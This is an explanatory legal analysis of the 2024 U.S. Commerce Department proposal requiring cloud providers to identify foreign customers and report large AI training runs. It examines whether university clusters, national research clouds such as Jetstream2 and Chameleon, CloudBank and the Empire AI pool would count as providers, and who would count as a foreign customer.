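# Applying cloud know-your-customer rules for AI training to university and public computing providers

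## The 2024 proposal and the kinds of public computing it might reach

In January 2024, the United States Department of Commerce proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing power. It would require them to identify their foreign customers and to tell the government when one of those customers trains a large artificial intelligence (AI) model on the rented machines. Commerce has not finalized the rule, so it is not yet binding. The proposal does not exclude universities, national research computing programs or publicly subsidized pools of AI chips, which also let people run software on computers that belong to someone else. It is unresolved whether the rule would or should apply to them.

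The trade name for this rented service is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer gets access to someone else's processing, storage or networks and chooses what software to run on them. They open an account, request a number of machines, connect to them over the internet, install the programs they need, and give the machines back at the end. The provider looks after the hardware. Web-based email is different because the company chooses the software and the customer only uses it.

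Renting cloud computing lets a company train an AI model without buying large numbers of expensive chips. It also gives hackers servers they can use briefly and abandon. The White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the executive order that led to the 2024 proposal, describes foreign attackers who work from rented American servers, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before officials can get information through legal process. Resellers, who obtain cloud computing from a provider and provide it to others, make these attackers even harder to trace.

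The know-your-customer duty in both the order and the proposal comes from banking. It legally requires a company to establish who a customer is before serving them, so a bank that opens an account without doing so breaks the law. Several industries have such duties, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, a summary of the 2024 proposal, and they help companies notice fraud, theft and support for terrorism. Cloud companies had no common practice for identifying customers. When Commerce asked in 2021 what they collected from a new customer, their answers had little in common beyond an email address and a means of payment.

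### From the 2021 order to the 2024 text

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions, which gives a president wide control over dealings with foreigners only while a declared national emergency lasts. The order uses the emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Barack Obama declared in April 2015.

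In section 1 of the order, Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. In section 2, he called for a power to restrict particular foreign users. Section 5 contains definitions that are reused in the later documents. The order does not mention AI.

The 180 days ran out in July 2021 with no proposal. On 24 September Commerce published an advance notice, a preliminary step in which an agency asks the public questions before proposing the text of a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce best known for export controls, summarizes the 21 comments received in its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Some commenters wanted the widest possible definition of a provider, to catch as much malicious activity as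 possible. Others feared that a wide definition would cover companies that sell finished software and no raw computing. Many worried about cost, and several asked for freedom to match their checks to the risk. A few thought the whole idea would fail because the attackers who matter most know how to get past an identity check.

Several of these comments shaped the proposed rule. The 2021 order had listed national identification numbers among the data a provider would have to collect, but Commerce dropped them because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be unduly burdensome. It clarified that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as an American provider. It also let each provider design its own verification method and created a way for providers with good security practices to obtain an exemption.

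More than two years passed between the advance notice and the proposal, and in that time a second order changed the project. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI policy with only a few paragraphs on rented computing. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose that providers report when a foreign person transacts with them to train a large AI model with capabilities that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Section 4.2(d) added that providers should make sure their foreign resellers verify identities. Biden's letter to Congress, printed with the order in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), presented these duties as additional steps under the same 2015 emergency. The order took its definitions of a provider, an account and a foreign person from Order 13984.

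On 29 January 2024, Commerce published a single proposed rule to carry out both orders and gave the public until 29 April to comment. The rule would add sections 7.300 to 7.310 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The proposal's two main duties have different triggers. The duty to identify customers comes from Order 13984 and would apply to every foreign customer, including one who rents a single small server to host a website. The duty to report comes from Order 14110 and would apply only to a covered transaction, meaning one made by or for a foreigner that leads, or might lead, to someone training a large AI model of the kind described. Most foreign customers would never trigger a report. When one did, the provider would have 15 days to file it, with details of the customer and the training run.

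The division between the orders is not exact. Commerce based the requirement that American providers police their foreign resellers' identity checks on Order 14110, even though the requirement concerns identification.

### The customer identification program, step by step

The identification half of the proposal centers on the customer identification program, the written procedures a provider would use to collect, verify and keep records of customers' identities. Every American IaaS provider would need a program suited to its size, its products and the risks its customers pose. A company that only resells another provider's service could, by agreement, adopt that provider's program.

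Under the program, the provider would first have to determine whether a prospective customer and all of its beneficial owners are U.S. persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who substantially controls a customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. A U.S. person is a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or anyone located in the United States. If the customer and all of its beneficial owners are U.S. persons, the rest of the rules would not apply to the account. The provider would have to use reasonable diligence to check any claim to be a U.S. person.

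For a foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner, the provider would then collect:

- a full legal name or business name;
- an address, the places from which the customer will use the service and, for an organization, the country or state under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, account number or virtual currency wallet;
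- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The proposal is loosely drafted in two places. It requires the whole list before the account opens, but a provider cannot log visits to an account that does not exist yet, so the last item only makes sense as a continuing record. The proposal is also inconsistent about whom the list covers. In the explanatory part, Commerce describes the list as the minimum for all prospective customers, including Americans, but the text of the rule applies it only to foreign ones. The narrower version would become law if Commerce adopted the text unchanged. Even then, a provider would have to ask all prospective customers something, because it cannot tell who is foreign until it has asked.

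The provider would then verify the customer's identity, also before the account opens. It could check documents, use other methods, or combine the two. It would need a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, a standard that leaves much to judgment. If an organization is opening the account and the ordinary checks fail or raise doubts, the provider would also look at the individuals behind the organization and those who sign for it.

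Some checks will fail for innocent reasons, and the program would have to specify in advance when the provider refuses an account, on what terms a customer may use one while checks continue (such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring), and when the provider closes it. It would also have to offer some redress to people whose identity the provider could not confirm or whose details a thief may have used. Commerce had not decided whether customers should get access before they are verified, and asked for comments.

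The provider would keep all the information it collected, copies or descriptions of the documents it relied on, the methods it used and their results, and an account of how it resolved any discrepancy. It would keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, a period Commerce chose to give law enforcement time to request them. Among the provider's staff, only those with a need to know could open the records. Customers would have to tell the provider when they add a beneficial owner, and the provider would periodically recheck its customer information.

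Each provider would certify its program to Commerce by filing a form that describes how it verifies identities and how it detects malicious activity and large training runs. The form would also state how many customers the provider has, list its foreign resellers, and account for each foreign customer still unverified, including the date the provider will cut that customer off. A new provider would file before taking its first foreign customer. Every provider would file again each year, attesting that it had reviewed its program and updated it for changes in its services and in the threats it faces.

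Commerce could request a provider's written program at any time, and the provider would have ten calendar days to submit it. If Commerce found shortcomings, the provider would have to fix them by a deadline Commerce sets and resubmit the program. Commerce could also assess compliance itself or request an audit, choosing providers by risk. One risk factor is the likelihood that a foreign person will use the provider's machines to train a large AI model of the kind that must be reported.

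Commerce estimated that each provider would need about 274 hours to learn the rule and set up the program, and about 91 hours a year to update and certify it. Identifying a single customer should take around twenty minutes. These figures are averages across companies, and an organization with no compliance staff could well need longer. Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

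### Special measures and penalties

The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce impose two kinds of special measures. The first would bar or restrict accounts for foreign persons located in a country where significant numbers of people use American cloud services for cyberattacks or resell them to attackers. The second would do the same for a particular foreign person with such a record. Before imposing either, the Secretary would consult the Departments of State, Defense, Justice and others, and weigh the harm to legitimate business. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, and a measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Country-wide measures matter most for research computing because they could shut out scientists who have done nothing wrong.

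The penalties come from the emergency powers statute. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Failing to maintain a program or file a certification would itself be a violation, even if no attacker used the service. For a provider that gives its computing time away, twice the value of the transaction may be very little, in which case the inflation-adjusted $250,000 limit would apply. Commerce would have to give notice of a civil penalty and allow 30 days for a written petition against it.

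### Where the proposal stands

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, Executive Order 14148 revoked Order 14110. Order 13984, from Trump's first term, remained in force. The clearest evidence is the notice a president issues each year to extend the 2015 emergency. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), dated 27 March 2025, lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and marks Order 14110 as revoked. A White House notice of the same title (2026) does the same and extends the emergency for a year beyond 1 April 2026.

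The two halves of the proposal therefore differ in their legal support. The identification duty still rests on Order 13984 and its emergency declaration. Commerce could finalize that half without any new instruction from the President, but nothing in the order obviously forces it to, because the order directed the Secretary to propose regulations and the Secretary has done so.

The legal basis for the reporting duty is much weaker. The emergency powers belong to the President, and a Secretary can use them only if the President delegates them. Section 4.2(e) of Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) delegated them for the AI reports and for the checks on foreign resellers, but that delegation ended when the order was revoked.

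A lawyer for Commerce could try to base the reporting duty on Order 13984 instead of Order 14110. Order 13984 has its own delegation of authority to do whatever its purposes require, and one of those purposes is to deter cyberattacks by keeping records of foreign transactions. The AI models in question are, by definition, ones that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal's authority citation names Order 13984 and omits Order 14110, so the reporting duty already formally rests on the older order.

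The argument looks strained, though not hopeless. Section 1 of Order 13984 is about who holds an account, and a report on the computation and dates of a training run goes well beyond that. Biden's letter to Congress also described the 2023 duties as additional, which suggests that the earlier order did not already cover them. A new executive order or an act of Congress would give Commerce a much safer legal basis for requiring training reports today. The checks on foreign resellers are more likely to survive, because Order 13984 does call for verifying the identity of foreign sub-lessees.

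No final rule, withdrawal or reissued text of the proposal had come to light by early December 2026. Each piece of evidence for this is weak on its own. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, but it is based on a copy collected in March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, names three priority actions for the Bureau of Industry and Security: a new framework for AI export controls, a process for copper tariffs, and looser controls on drones. The absence of the cloud proposal suggests only that it was not urgent, since an agency can keep working on a rule it doesn't list as a priority.

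The export controls on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 are separate from the 2024 proposal and do not turn it into law. The two rules have different rule numbers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes a license requirement for chips in data centers that supply significant computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the newer rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits on chip shipments.

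### Three kinds of public computing provider

The Commerce Department does not seem to have considered universities when it estimated how many organizations its rule would affect. Its Bureau of Industry and Security put the number between 25 and 1,837, and neither figure includes academic computing centers. The low figure covers a core group of cloud companies. The high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, because the bureau reasoned that any of them might resell cloud services.

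Commerce also declared that the rule would create no federal mandate for state governments, which seems to conflict with requiring a state university to run a customer identification program. The declaration is weak evidence that state universities would be exempt, because it covers the private sector too, on which the rule would plainly impose duties. It appears to be a standard formula with a technical meaning. Commerce considered exempting small entities as a class and refused, because it thought that unchecked access through even a small provider could let attackers reach the wider network. That reasoning suggests it might also be reluctant to exempt universities.

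Academic clusters, national research clouds and subsidized pools of AI chips can all be called public computing providers. They distribute computing time mainly for research, and mainly by some test other than willingness to pay. Much of it is granted to research projects as allocations, each usually held by a lead researcher who adds other users. The providers differ a good deal in who owns the machines and who decides who gets access.

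A campus cluster is a set of linked computers that a university runs for its own researchers. On Stanford University's cluster, Sherlock, professors and their research groups can use a common share for free. A group that wants more can buy its own machines, which join the cluster and can be used by others when idle. Most users are students or employees, so the university already knows who they are and has usually seen their documents. A know-your-customer duty would therefore mostly repeat checks made by the admissions and personnel offices, except for outside collaborators, who get access through a professor's sponsorship.

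A national research cloud offers the same service across a country. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has supported one called ACCESS since 2022. A lead researcher applies to ACCESS for credits and exchanges them for time on machines that universities and supercomputing centers operate. One is Jetstream2 at Indiana University, where users start virtual computers and choose the operating system, much as they would with a commercial cloud company. The lead researcher then adds collaborators, who may work at other institutions. One body therefore grants the time, another runs the hardware, and neither picks the individual users. It is unclear which of the two would write the customer identification program, or whether both would.

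Subsidized pools of graphics processing units (GPUs) are newer and narrower than campus clusters and national programs. Developers train most large AI models on GPUs, which cost more than many universities can afford alone. In New York, the state government and private donors have paid for a shared pool called Empire AI. Its machines are at the University at Buffalo, and its founding members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems. Researchers get access through their own institutions. Because such a pool gathers AI chips in one place, it is the most likely of the three kinds of provider to face the reporting duty, if that duty ever takes effect. Campus clusters and national programs, whose users run work ranging from climate simulations to protein models, would mostly need to consider the identification duty.

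The program's steps don't fit any of the three neatly. Payment data is the clearest example. A commercial provider learns a lot from a card number, and the proposal lists payment as a separate category. A researcher with a free allocation has no card on file, and the nearest thing to a source of payment may be a grant or a university's budget. The list allows other payment sources, so a provider could perhaps record the grant number. That would complete the form but reveal very little about the person using the system, whom the lead researcher may have added to the project the week before.

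## Whether a university or public computer counts as a cloud provider

Most public computing providers would probably count as cloud providers under the 2024 proposal. The case is strongest for research clouds that give outside researchers a whole virtual computer, and weakest for a university cluster that serves only the university's own staff and students. Commerce wrote its definitions with cloud companies in mind, and universities do many of the same things without a sales contract, so it is unclear whether several systems would count.

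### The definitions

The proposal would bind every U.S. IaaS provider, which section 7.301 (reproduced in full by AGORA) defines as any U.S. person that offers an IaaS product. The product must be "offered to a consumer, including complimentary or 'trial' offerings," and must supply "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources." The consumer must be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined, including operating systems and applications." Under the definition, consumers typically do not manage most of the hardware but do control the operating systems, the storage and the programs they install. The product must also be owned by a U.S. person or operate in the United States.

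An account is a "formal business relationship" set up to provide such a product to a person, with a record of the transactions. A reseller account is an account for someone who will offer all or part of the product to a third party. A U.S. reseller is a U.S. person who holds a reseller account.

The proposal takes this wording from Trump (2021), *Executive Order 13984*. Most of it closely follows a definition of cloud computing that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, published in 2011. The order refers to software that is "not predefined" where NIST wrote "arbitrary software," so the two phrases probably mean much the same. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it said it had drafted the text to match how the industry and the public understand such services. The NIST document is therefore a sensible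 guide where the proposal leaves a word undefined, though it is not binding.

### Elements that public providers plainly meet

A private university is a corporation organized under American law, which makes it a U.S. person. A state university is usually a U.S. person too. Many have corporate boards that own property and sign contracts, and the definition of an entity ends with the catch-all "other organization." A foreign branch counts as part of the American institution, but a separately incorporated campus abroad might not be covered, since Commerce would exclude the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

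Every computing center supplies processing and storage. The definition covers both virtual computers that share one physical machine and whole servers assigned to a single person, so how a center divides up its machines makes no difference. It also covers managed services, where the provider handles part of the system's configuration or maintenance.

Providing computing for free also does not exempt a university, because the definition expressly includes complimentary offerings. A university could reply that "complimentary" appears next to "trial," and that both words describe free samples from a company that hopes to sell something later. It could add that Trump's 2021 order opens by describing servers "offered for rent or lease" and that section 1 concerns lessees and sub-lessees, while people who use a university's free computing are not renting it.

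A university or public computer probably counts as a cloud provider even if it is free to use, though the argument that it doesn't has some force. The definition is not limited to companies that sell computing, and a free server is as useful to an attacker as a rented one. Public computing is also often only partly free. On Stanford's Sherlock cluster, for example, some research groups buy their own machines.

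### Offering a service to a consumer

The proposal defines neither "offers" nor "consumer." In American law, a consumer is often an individual who buys something for personal or household use. Commerce cannot have intended that meaning, because it would exclude nearly all of the cloud industry's business customers. *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024), filed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, treats a consumer as either an individual or a business. NIST uses the word for whoever uses the cloud service, which clearly includes a research laboratory.

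It is harder to decide whether a university "offers" a service. A university that buys a cluster for its own chemists is, in one sense, equipping its employees, as it does when it buys them microscopes. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the proposal that the definition covers services where a consumer "contracts with a third party to provide access to this hardware." A professor who uses their employer's cluster has not contracted with a third party. Students are a less clear case because they are not employees but are not outsiders in any ordinary sense either.

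The NIST document supports the opposite reading. It describes a private cloud as one used exclusively by a single organization, and gives the organization's business units as an example of consumers. By that definition, a chemistry department could be a consumer of its own university's service. But Commerce did not adopt the private-cloud category, and NIST was classifying technology, not deciding who should verify customers' identities. Treating internal departments as customers would also make any company with an internal data center a cloud provider, which would raise the number of regulated organizations far above any Commerce estimate.

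However, a cluster does not have to be open to everyone to be covered. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, covers computer storage and processing only when they are provided "to the public." The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that the Act's definition is otherwise similar to the proposal's and that most IaaS providers would fall under both. The proposal omits the words "to the public." A computer open only to researchers from ten member universities could therefore be an IaaS product without being covered by the privacy law.

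The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that the Act bars providers from including customers' details in the proposed AI training reports to Commerce without a subpoena or similar legal process. It suggests limiting the reporting duty to providers the Act does not cover as one remedy. That would leave some closed academic systems among the few providers required to report.

A university probably "offers" computing once it gives computing time to someone it neither employs nor teaches, because the cluster is then hard to describe as purely internal equipment. Many campus clusters do this on a small scale when a professor sponsors a collaborator from elsewhere. The university can argue that the guest is helping with its own research, which is often true. But the proposal sets no minimum number of outside users, so a cluster with 3,000 internal users and 40 guests could count as an IaaS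 product with respect to the guests.

### Control of the software

Many academic systems let users run their own programs but not their own operating system. Whether such a system meets the definition depends on how one reads "including operating systems and applications." If the phrase lists what the consumer must be able to install, a system with a fixed operating system falls outside the definition. If it only gives examples of software, any system that runs a user's own program meets it. The sentence about what consumers typically control supports the first reading, and the explicit coverage of managed services supports the second.

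"Platform as a service" is the cloud industry's term for services where the provider controls the operating system and the customer supplies the program. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, reads the proposal as already excluding these services because it considers their software predefined, and it asked Commerce to say so explicitly. A university could adopt BSA's reading and argue that its cluster is a platform.

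The exclusion BSA drafted would not fit a cluster well, though. It covers services that customers use primarily for the provider's integrated tools and applications. Researchers use a cluster mostly for its processors, and many bring all their code with them.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centers and domain registries, proposed a narrower definition that would help universities even less. Software would count as "not predefined" only if the customer had complete control over its contents and capabilities, not if the customer merely chose from a menu of ready-made scripts. This would exempt a blogging site, but a cluster would still meet the test because a physicist who writes and compiles a simulation has complete control over it. The coalition would also limit "software" to applications able to run code that could harm other systems,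 but a general-purpose computer can run such code unless its operator prevents it.

Commerce's own examples weaken the operating-system argument further. Under its reading, IaaS products would include content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers; proxy services, which relay internet traffic; and domain name resolution, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objects that none of these lets a customer install and run software, so the examples contradict the definition. The objection seems right, but if Commerce reads the definition broadly enough to include a service that merely relays traffic, it would have trouble explaining why the definition excludes a supercomputer that runs whatever program a user submits.

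### The formal business relationship

An allocation is certainly formal, since the lead researcher has to accept terms of use and the computing center logs how the project uses its credits or hours. It is unclear whether an allocation counts as "business," which can mean commerce for profit or an organization's dealings with the people it serves.

Covering free trials suggests the wider meaning of "business," because Commerce would require an identity check even for someone who has paid nothing. A university can answer that a free trial is the start of a commercial relationship, whereas a grant of computing time leads to published research. Both arguments rest on little more than the wording. Commerce could settle the matter by adding "whether or not for profit" or by deleting "business."

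Winning this argument might help a university less than it hopes, because the definition of a provider does not mention accounts. A university that offered an IaaS product but opened no "accounts" would still be a provider, and Section 7.302 would still require it to maintain a written customer identification program, even though it would have no one to identify. Commerce is very unlikely to have wanted that result. An official would probably avoid it by reading "business relationship" broadly, but a judge could equally conclude that the rule was never meant to cover noncommercial services. It is also unclear who the customer would be when one researcher holds the allocation and twenty others use it.

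### How many providers Commerce had in mind

Commerce's estimate of 25 to 1,837 affected providers gives some idea of the scope it intended. It reached the low figure by assuming that the main cloud companies sell directly to customers and that no American reseller is involved. The high figure includes telecommunications resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security thought most of them resell no cloud computing and so would not be affected, but it had no data on how many do. For its paperwork estimate, the Bureau assumed that 929 providers, close to the midpoint of the range, would certify their programs.

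These numbers are rough, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition called the low figure of 25 "implausibly small" for a definition this wide. It thought a better comparison was the census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which had more than 17,000 entities in 2021, nearly 700 times as many. The coalition took the size of the gap as evidence that the definition is incoherent, and doubted that the two employees Commerce had planned for could oversee so many organizations.

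If even 250 universities were providers, the low estimate would be wrong by a factor of ten. The officials who prepared it were evidently thinking of companies that sell cloud computing, and a university could cite this to support a narrow reading of an ambiguous word. But an estimate cannot override a definition, and Commerce left some room for a broader reading when it acknowledged that the rule might affect groups "not easily categorized at present."

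Other evidence suggests that Commerce wanted a broad rule. The Bureau called its definition "expansive" and said it should cover a broad range of products that attackers could use. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the breadth intentional. So although the estimate shows whom Commerce expected to regulate, Commerce did not want to limit the definition to those providers.

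Commenters also often complained about the rule's breadth. According to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), another law firm's summary, Commerce received 522 submissions, and some commenters asked for a narrower range of products and providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that, because "software" and "predefined" were undefined, the rule could extend to cloud storage for family photographs, sites that accept uploaded résumés, and even pages with a free-form comment box. The concern had some basis, since the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, had urged Commerce to count web hosting and domain name registration as IaaS. Commerce refused to include domain name registration, reasoning that a registrar supplies no computing resource.

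The Blockchain Association (2024), a trade group for digital-asset companies, argued that Commerce's proposal did not cover blockchain participants because it never mentioned blockchains, and asked Commerce to confirm this in the final rule. Universities could make the same request, but their omission from the proposal would be a weaker argument. Blockchain participants can at least say that their infrastructure differs from conventional cloud computing, while a research cloud that starts virtual machines for its users supplies the same service as a cloud company.

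### The definitions applied to real systems

Stanford's Sherlock is a typical batch cluster. A user logs in to a shared entry machine and writes a short script that specifies the program to run, the number of processors it needs and the time it will take. Scheduling software holds the job in a queue until enough machines are free, runs it and saves the results. Users can compile programs and install them in their own folders. Stanford's staff maintain the operating system, and ordinary users have no administrator rights.

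Stanford could therefore argue that Sherlock does not count as a cloud provider, first because it serves mainly Stanford's own people, and second because they do not control the operating system. The first argument should succeed for a purely internal user, since no third party is involved. It is much weaker for a sponsored guest, so Stanford would have to rely on the second, which Commerce's reading of its own definition makes difficult. Many clusters also let users package a program with most of an operating system's files in a container. This leaves only the core of the operating system outside the user's control, which further weakens the second argument.

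Jetstream2, a research cloud that offers virtual machines, has neither defense. A researcher chooses a ready-made system image or uploads one, picks a size and starts a virtual computer with full administrator rights. It can run for months and host a public website. Indiana University operates the hardware, and users come from institutions all over the country, so the university is serving outsiders. This is close to the kind of rented server that the 2021 order was meant to address, except that researchers get access through a peer-reviewed allocation process.

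The split between Indiana and ACCESS, which grants the credits, does not change the answer much. Indiana is the most likely provider because it supplies the machines. ACCESS would be a reseller only if it held an account for Jetstream2's computing and offered that computing to others, which it does not appear to do. No rule in the proposal lets a provider adopt an allocation body's procedures, but Indiana could still use ACCESS's checks as part of its own program.

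Chameleon is a research cloud, built as a testbed where computer scientists experiment on the machines themselves. The University of Chicago leads it, and much of its hardware is there and at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. An approved project reserves physical servers for a limited period under what Chameleon's software calls a lease. Users can then install an operating system of their choice and even modify its core. The definition of an IaaS product mentions "bare-metal servers" by name. Of these cases, Chameleon fits the definition most clearly, although its users are mostly academics studying topics such as network performance.

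The Department of Energy owns the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A contractor, UT-Battelle, runs the laboratory for the department. Researchers from universities and companies compete for time on Frontier, and their institutions sign a user agreement with UT-Battelle before the researchers can log in. Use is free for researchers who will publish their results, but they pay for proprietary work. They submit batch jobs much as they would on Sherlock.

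Frontier serves outsiders under written agreements, so the arguments against coverage based on "offers" and "business relationship" are weaker here than on a campus. UT-Battelle is a private company and plainly a U.S. person. It signs the agreements, and a provider does not have to own what it offers, which weakens any argument that the Department of Energy makes the offer and UT-Battelle only operates the machine. Its better argument is that the operating system is fixed. Coverage is uncertain but somewhat more likely than not.

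CloudBank is a program that the University of California San Diego leads with money from the National Science Foundation. It arranges accounts with companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft for researchers whose grants include money for cloud computing. CloudBank handles the bills and tracks the spending, but it owns no large machine, and researchers work directly in the company's control panel.

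The computing is plainly an IaaS product, so the only doubt is whether CloudBank is a reseller. A reseller account exists when someone obtains the product in order to "offer" it to a third party. Because the definition uses "offer" rather than "sell," a program that adds no markup can still be a reseller. If the university holds a master account and opens smaller accounts under it for researchers elsewhere, the arrangement fits the definition well. If Amazon contracts with each researcher and CloudBank only pays the bill, CloudBank looks more like a sponsor. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted the definition limited to products bought for resale with the provider's express permission. That limit would not obviously exclude CloudBank, because its suppliers know what it does.

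Whether a university counts as a cloud provider depends heavily on small differences in paperwork. A university that gives researchers promotional codes to redeem in their own Google accounts has nothing to resell. One that buys cloud computing under a single contract for its own employees is arguably not offering it to a third party. But if the same university lets outside collaborators use that contract, it starts to resemble CloudBank.

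The Bureau of Industry and Security would treat a U.S. reseller as a full provider. The simplest way for a reseller to comply is to adopt the original supplier's identification program, but this option is open only to an organization that is "only a reseller." Read literally, that condition could exclude CloudBank, because it is part of the University of California, which also operates its own supercomputers. However, the definition of an entity includes a "subgroup," so CloudBank might argue that it is a separate entity from the rest of the university.

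The consortium behind the Empire AI computing pool is a nonprofit organization, so it is a U.S. person even though much of its money comes from the State of New York. Columbia and Cornell are legally separate from it, so it is harder to argue that the consortium is only equipping its own staff. The members could answer that they created the pool together and are in effect sharing their own equipment. But the definition of an entity expressly includes a joint venture, so the consortium can be the provider and its members' researchers the consumers. If those researchers can only submit jobs, the operating-system argument applies here too. If they receive virtual machines, the pool is hard to distinguish from Jetstream2.

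### Whether a government agency can be a provider

Federal agencies run a few public computers directly. NASA runs supercomputers in California, and the National Institutes of Health runs a cluster for its own scientists. The National Science Foundation would not become a provider by funding Jetstream2, because paying for a machine is different from offering it.

The definition of an entity ends with the word "organization," which in ordinary English includes an agency. But American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government unless the context shows that it does. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019) when it held that a federal agency was not a "person" that could use certain procedures to challenge patents. A court would probably start from the same presumption when reading a rule that imposes penalties.

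The 2021 order contains evidence for both readings. In section 7(a), Trump treated departments and agencies as enforcers of the order by directing all of them to help carry it out. Section 7(e) denies anyone a right to sue the United States, its "departments, agencies, or entities," its staff "or any other person." Listing agencies separately from entities suggests that they differ, but "any other person" implies that everything earlier in the list is also a person. Neither phrase is strong evidence, because nearly every executive order ends with this paragraph.

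A federal agency is probably not a provider, because courts presume that general rules don't bind the federal government, and it would be strange for Commerce to fine another agency, such as NASA. Some doubt remains because BSA noted that providers would have to identify government customers as well as private ones. The definition of a customer covers only individuals and entities, so if BSA is right, at least some governments are entities. BSA's point mostly concerns foreign governments, however, and Commerce could remove the doubt about federal agencies in one sentence.

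The presumption helps state universities less. The Supreme Court has applied it to states as well, but a university with its own corporate board counts as a "corporation" under the definition of an entity. A state government office that ran a computing pool directly would have a better argument.

### Likely answers for each kind of system

| System | Would the operator be a provider? | Clear or arguable | What decides it |
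|---|---|---|---|
| Batch cluster used only by the university's own staff and students (most of Sherlock's use) | Probably not | Arguable | No third party receives the service, and users do not control the operating system |
| Batch cluster that also admits outside researchers | Probably, as far as the outsiders are concerned | Arguable | Whether running one's own programs is enough without control of the operating system |
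| Virtual machines for researchers nationwide (Jetstream2) | Yes | Clear | Outside users have full control of a virtual computer |
| Whole servers for approved projects (Chameleon) | Yes | Clear | The definition names bare-metal servers |
| National laboratory machine run by a contractor (Frontier) | Somewhat more likely than not | Arguable | The fixed operating system, and whether the contractor or the Department of Energy makes the offer |
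| Program that passes on commercial cloud accounts (CloudBank) | Probably, as a U.S. reseller | Arguable | Whether the program holds the account or only pays the bill |
| University that hands out promotional codes for commercial clouds | No | Clear | The researcher's account is with the cloud company |
| State-funded pool run by a nonprofit consortium (Empire AI) | Probably | Arguable | Whether members' researchers are third parties, and how much of the software they control |
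| Computer that a federal agency runs itself | Probably not | Arguable | Whether an agency is an "entity" |

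## Who counts as a foreign customer on a shared research computer

A university that counts as a cloud provider would have to verify its foreign customers, but most foreign students on its campus would not count as foreign customers because the 2024 proposal treats everyone in the United States as a U.S. person, regardless of citizenship. The harder cases are people who use the computer from abroad, especially those who never applied for access because a colleague added them to a project.

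### Customers and U.S. persons

In AGORA's copy of section 7.301, a customer is any person or organization that makes a contract with a provider to open or keep an account. A foreign person is any individual or entity that is not a U.S. person, and a foreign customer is a customer who is a foreign person. A foreign person can therefore use the machine without being a foreign customer.

On a research computer, the customer is whoever agreed to the terms of the allocation. This is often the lead researcher, but on the Frontier supercomputer it is more likely to be the researcher's institution, which signs the user agreement. Computing staff usually use "account" to mean a username and password, but in the proposal it means the formal relationship behind the usernames. A single allocation can have fifty usernames under it.

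The definition of a U.S. person ends with "any person located in the United States." It sets no minimum stay and does not mention visas. A doctoral student from China who lives in Ohio is a U.S. person, and so is a German professor visiting for a week. Even if the student held an allocation in their own name, the university would not have to run the foreign-customer identity checks on them. Deemed-export rules depend on nationality instead. Showing the same student controlled source code in Ohio counts as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The export control in force since 19 November 2026 uses a third test, which Morrison Foerster describes as where a company or its ultimate parent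 is headquartered.

The law firm Steptoe finds the location test consistent with other American national security rules, and notes that many foreign companies with operations in the United States may also meet it. The proposal has no test for an organization located in several countries, so a foreign university with an office in Washington could argue by the same logic that it is located in the United States. That argument seems weak, since it would let any foreign organization escape the rule by renting an office.

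Because of the duty of reasonable diligence, the university could not just take the student's word for where they live. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complains that Commerce gives no guidance on what information would be sufficient, even for a service with little computing power and almost no risk of abuse. Steptoe expects that providers may have to apply most of the program to every account holder. That should be less of a burden for a university than for a cloud company, because a university already has records of its own people.

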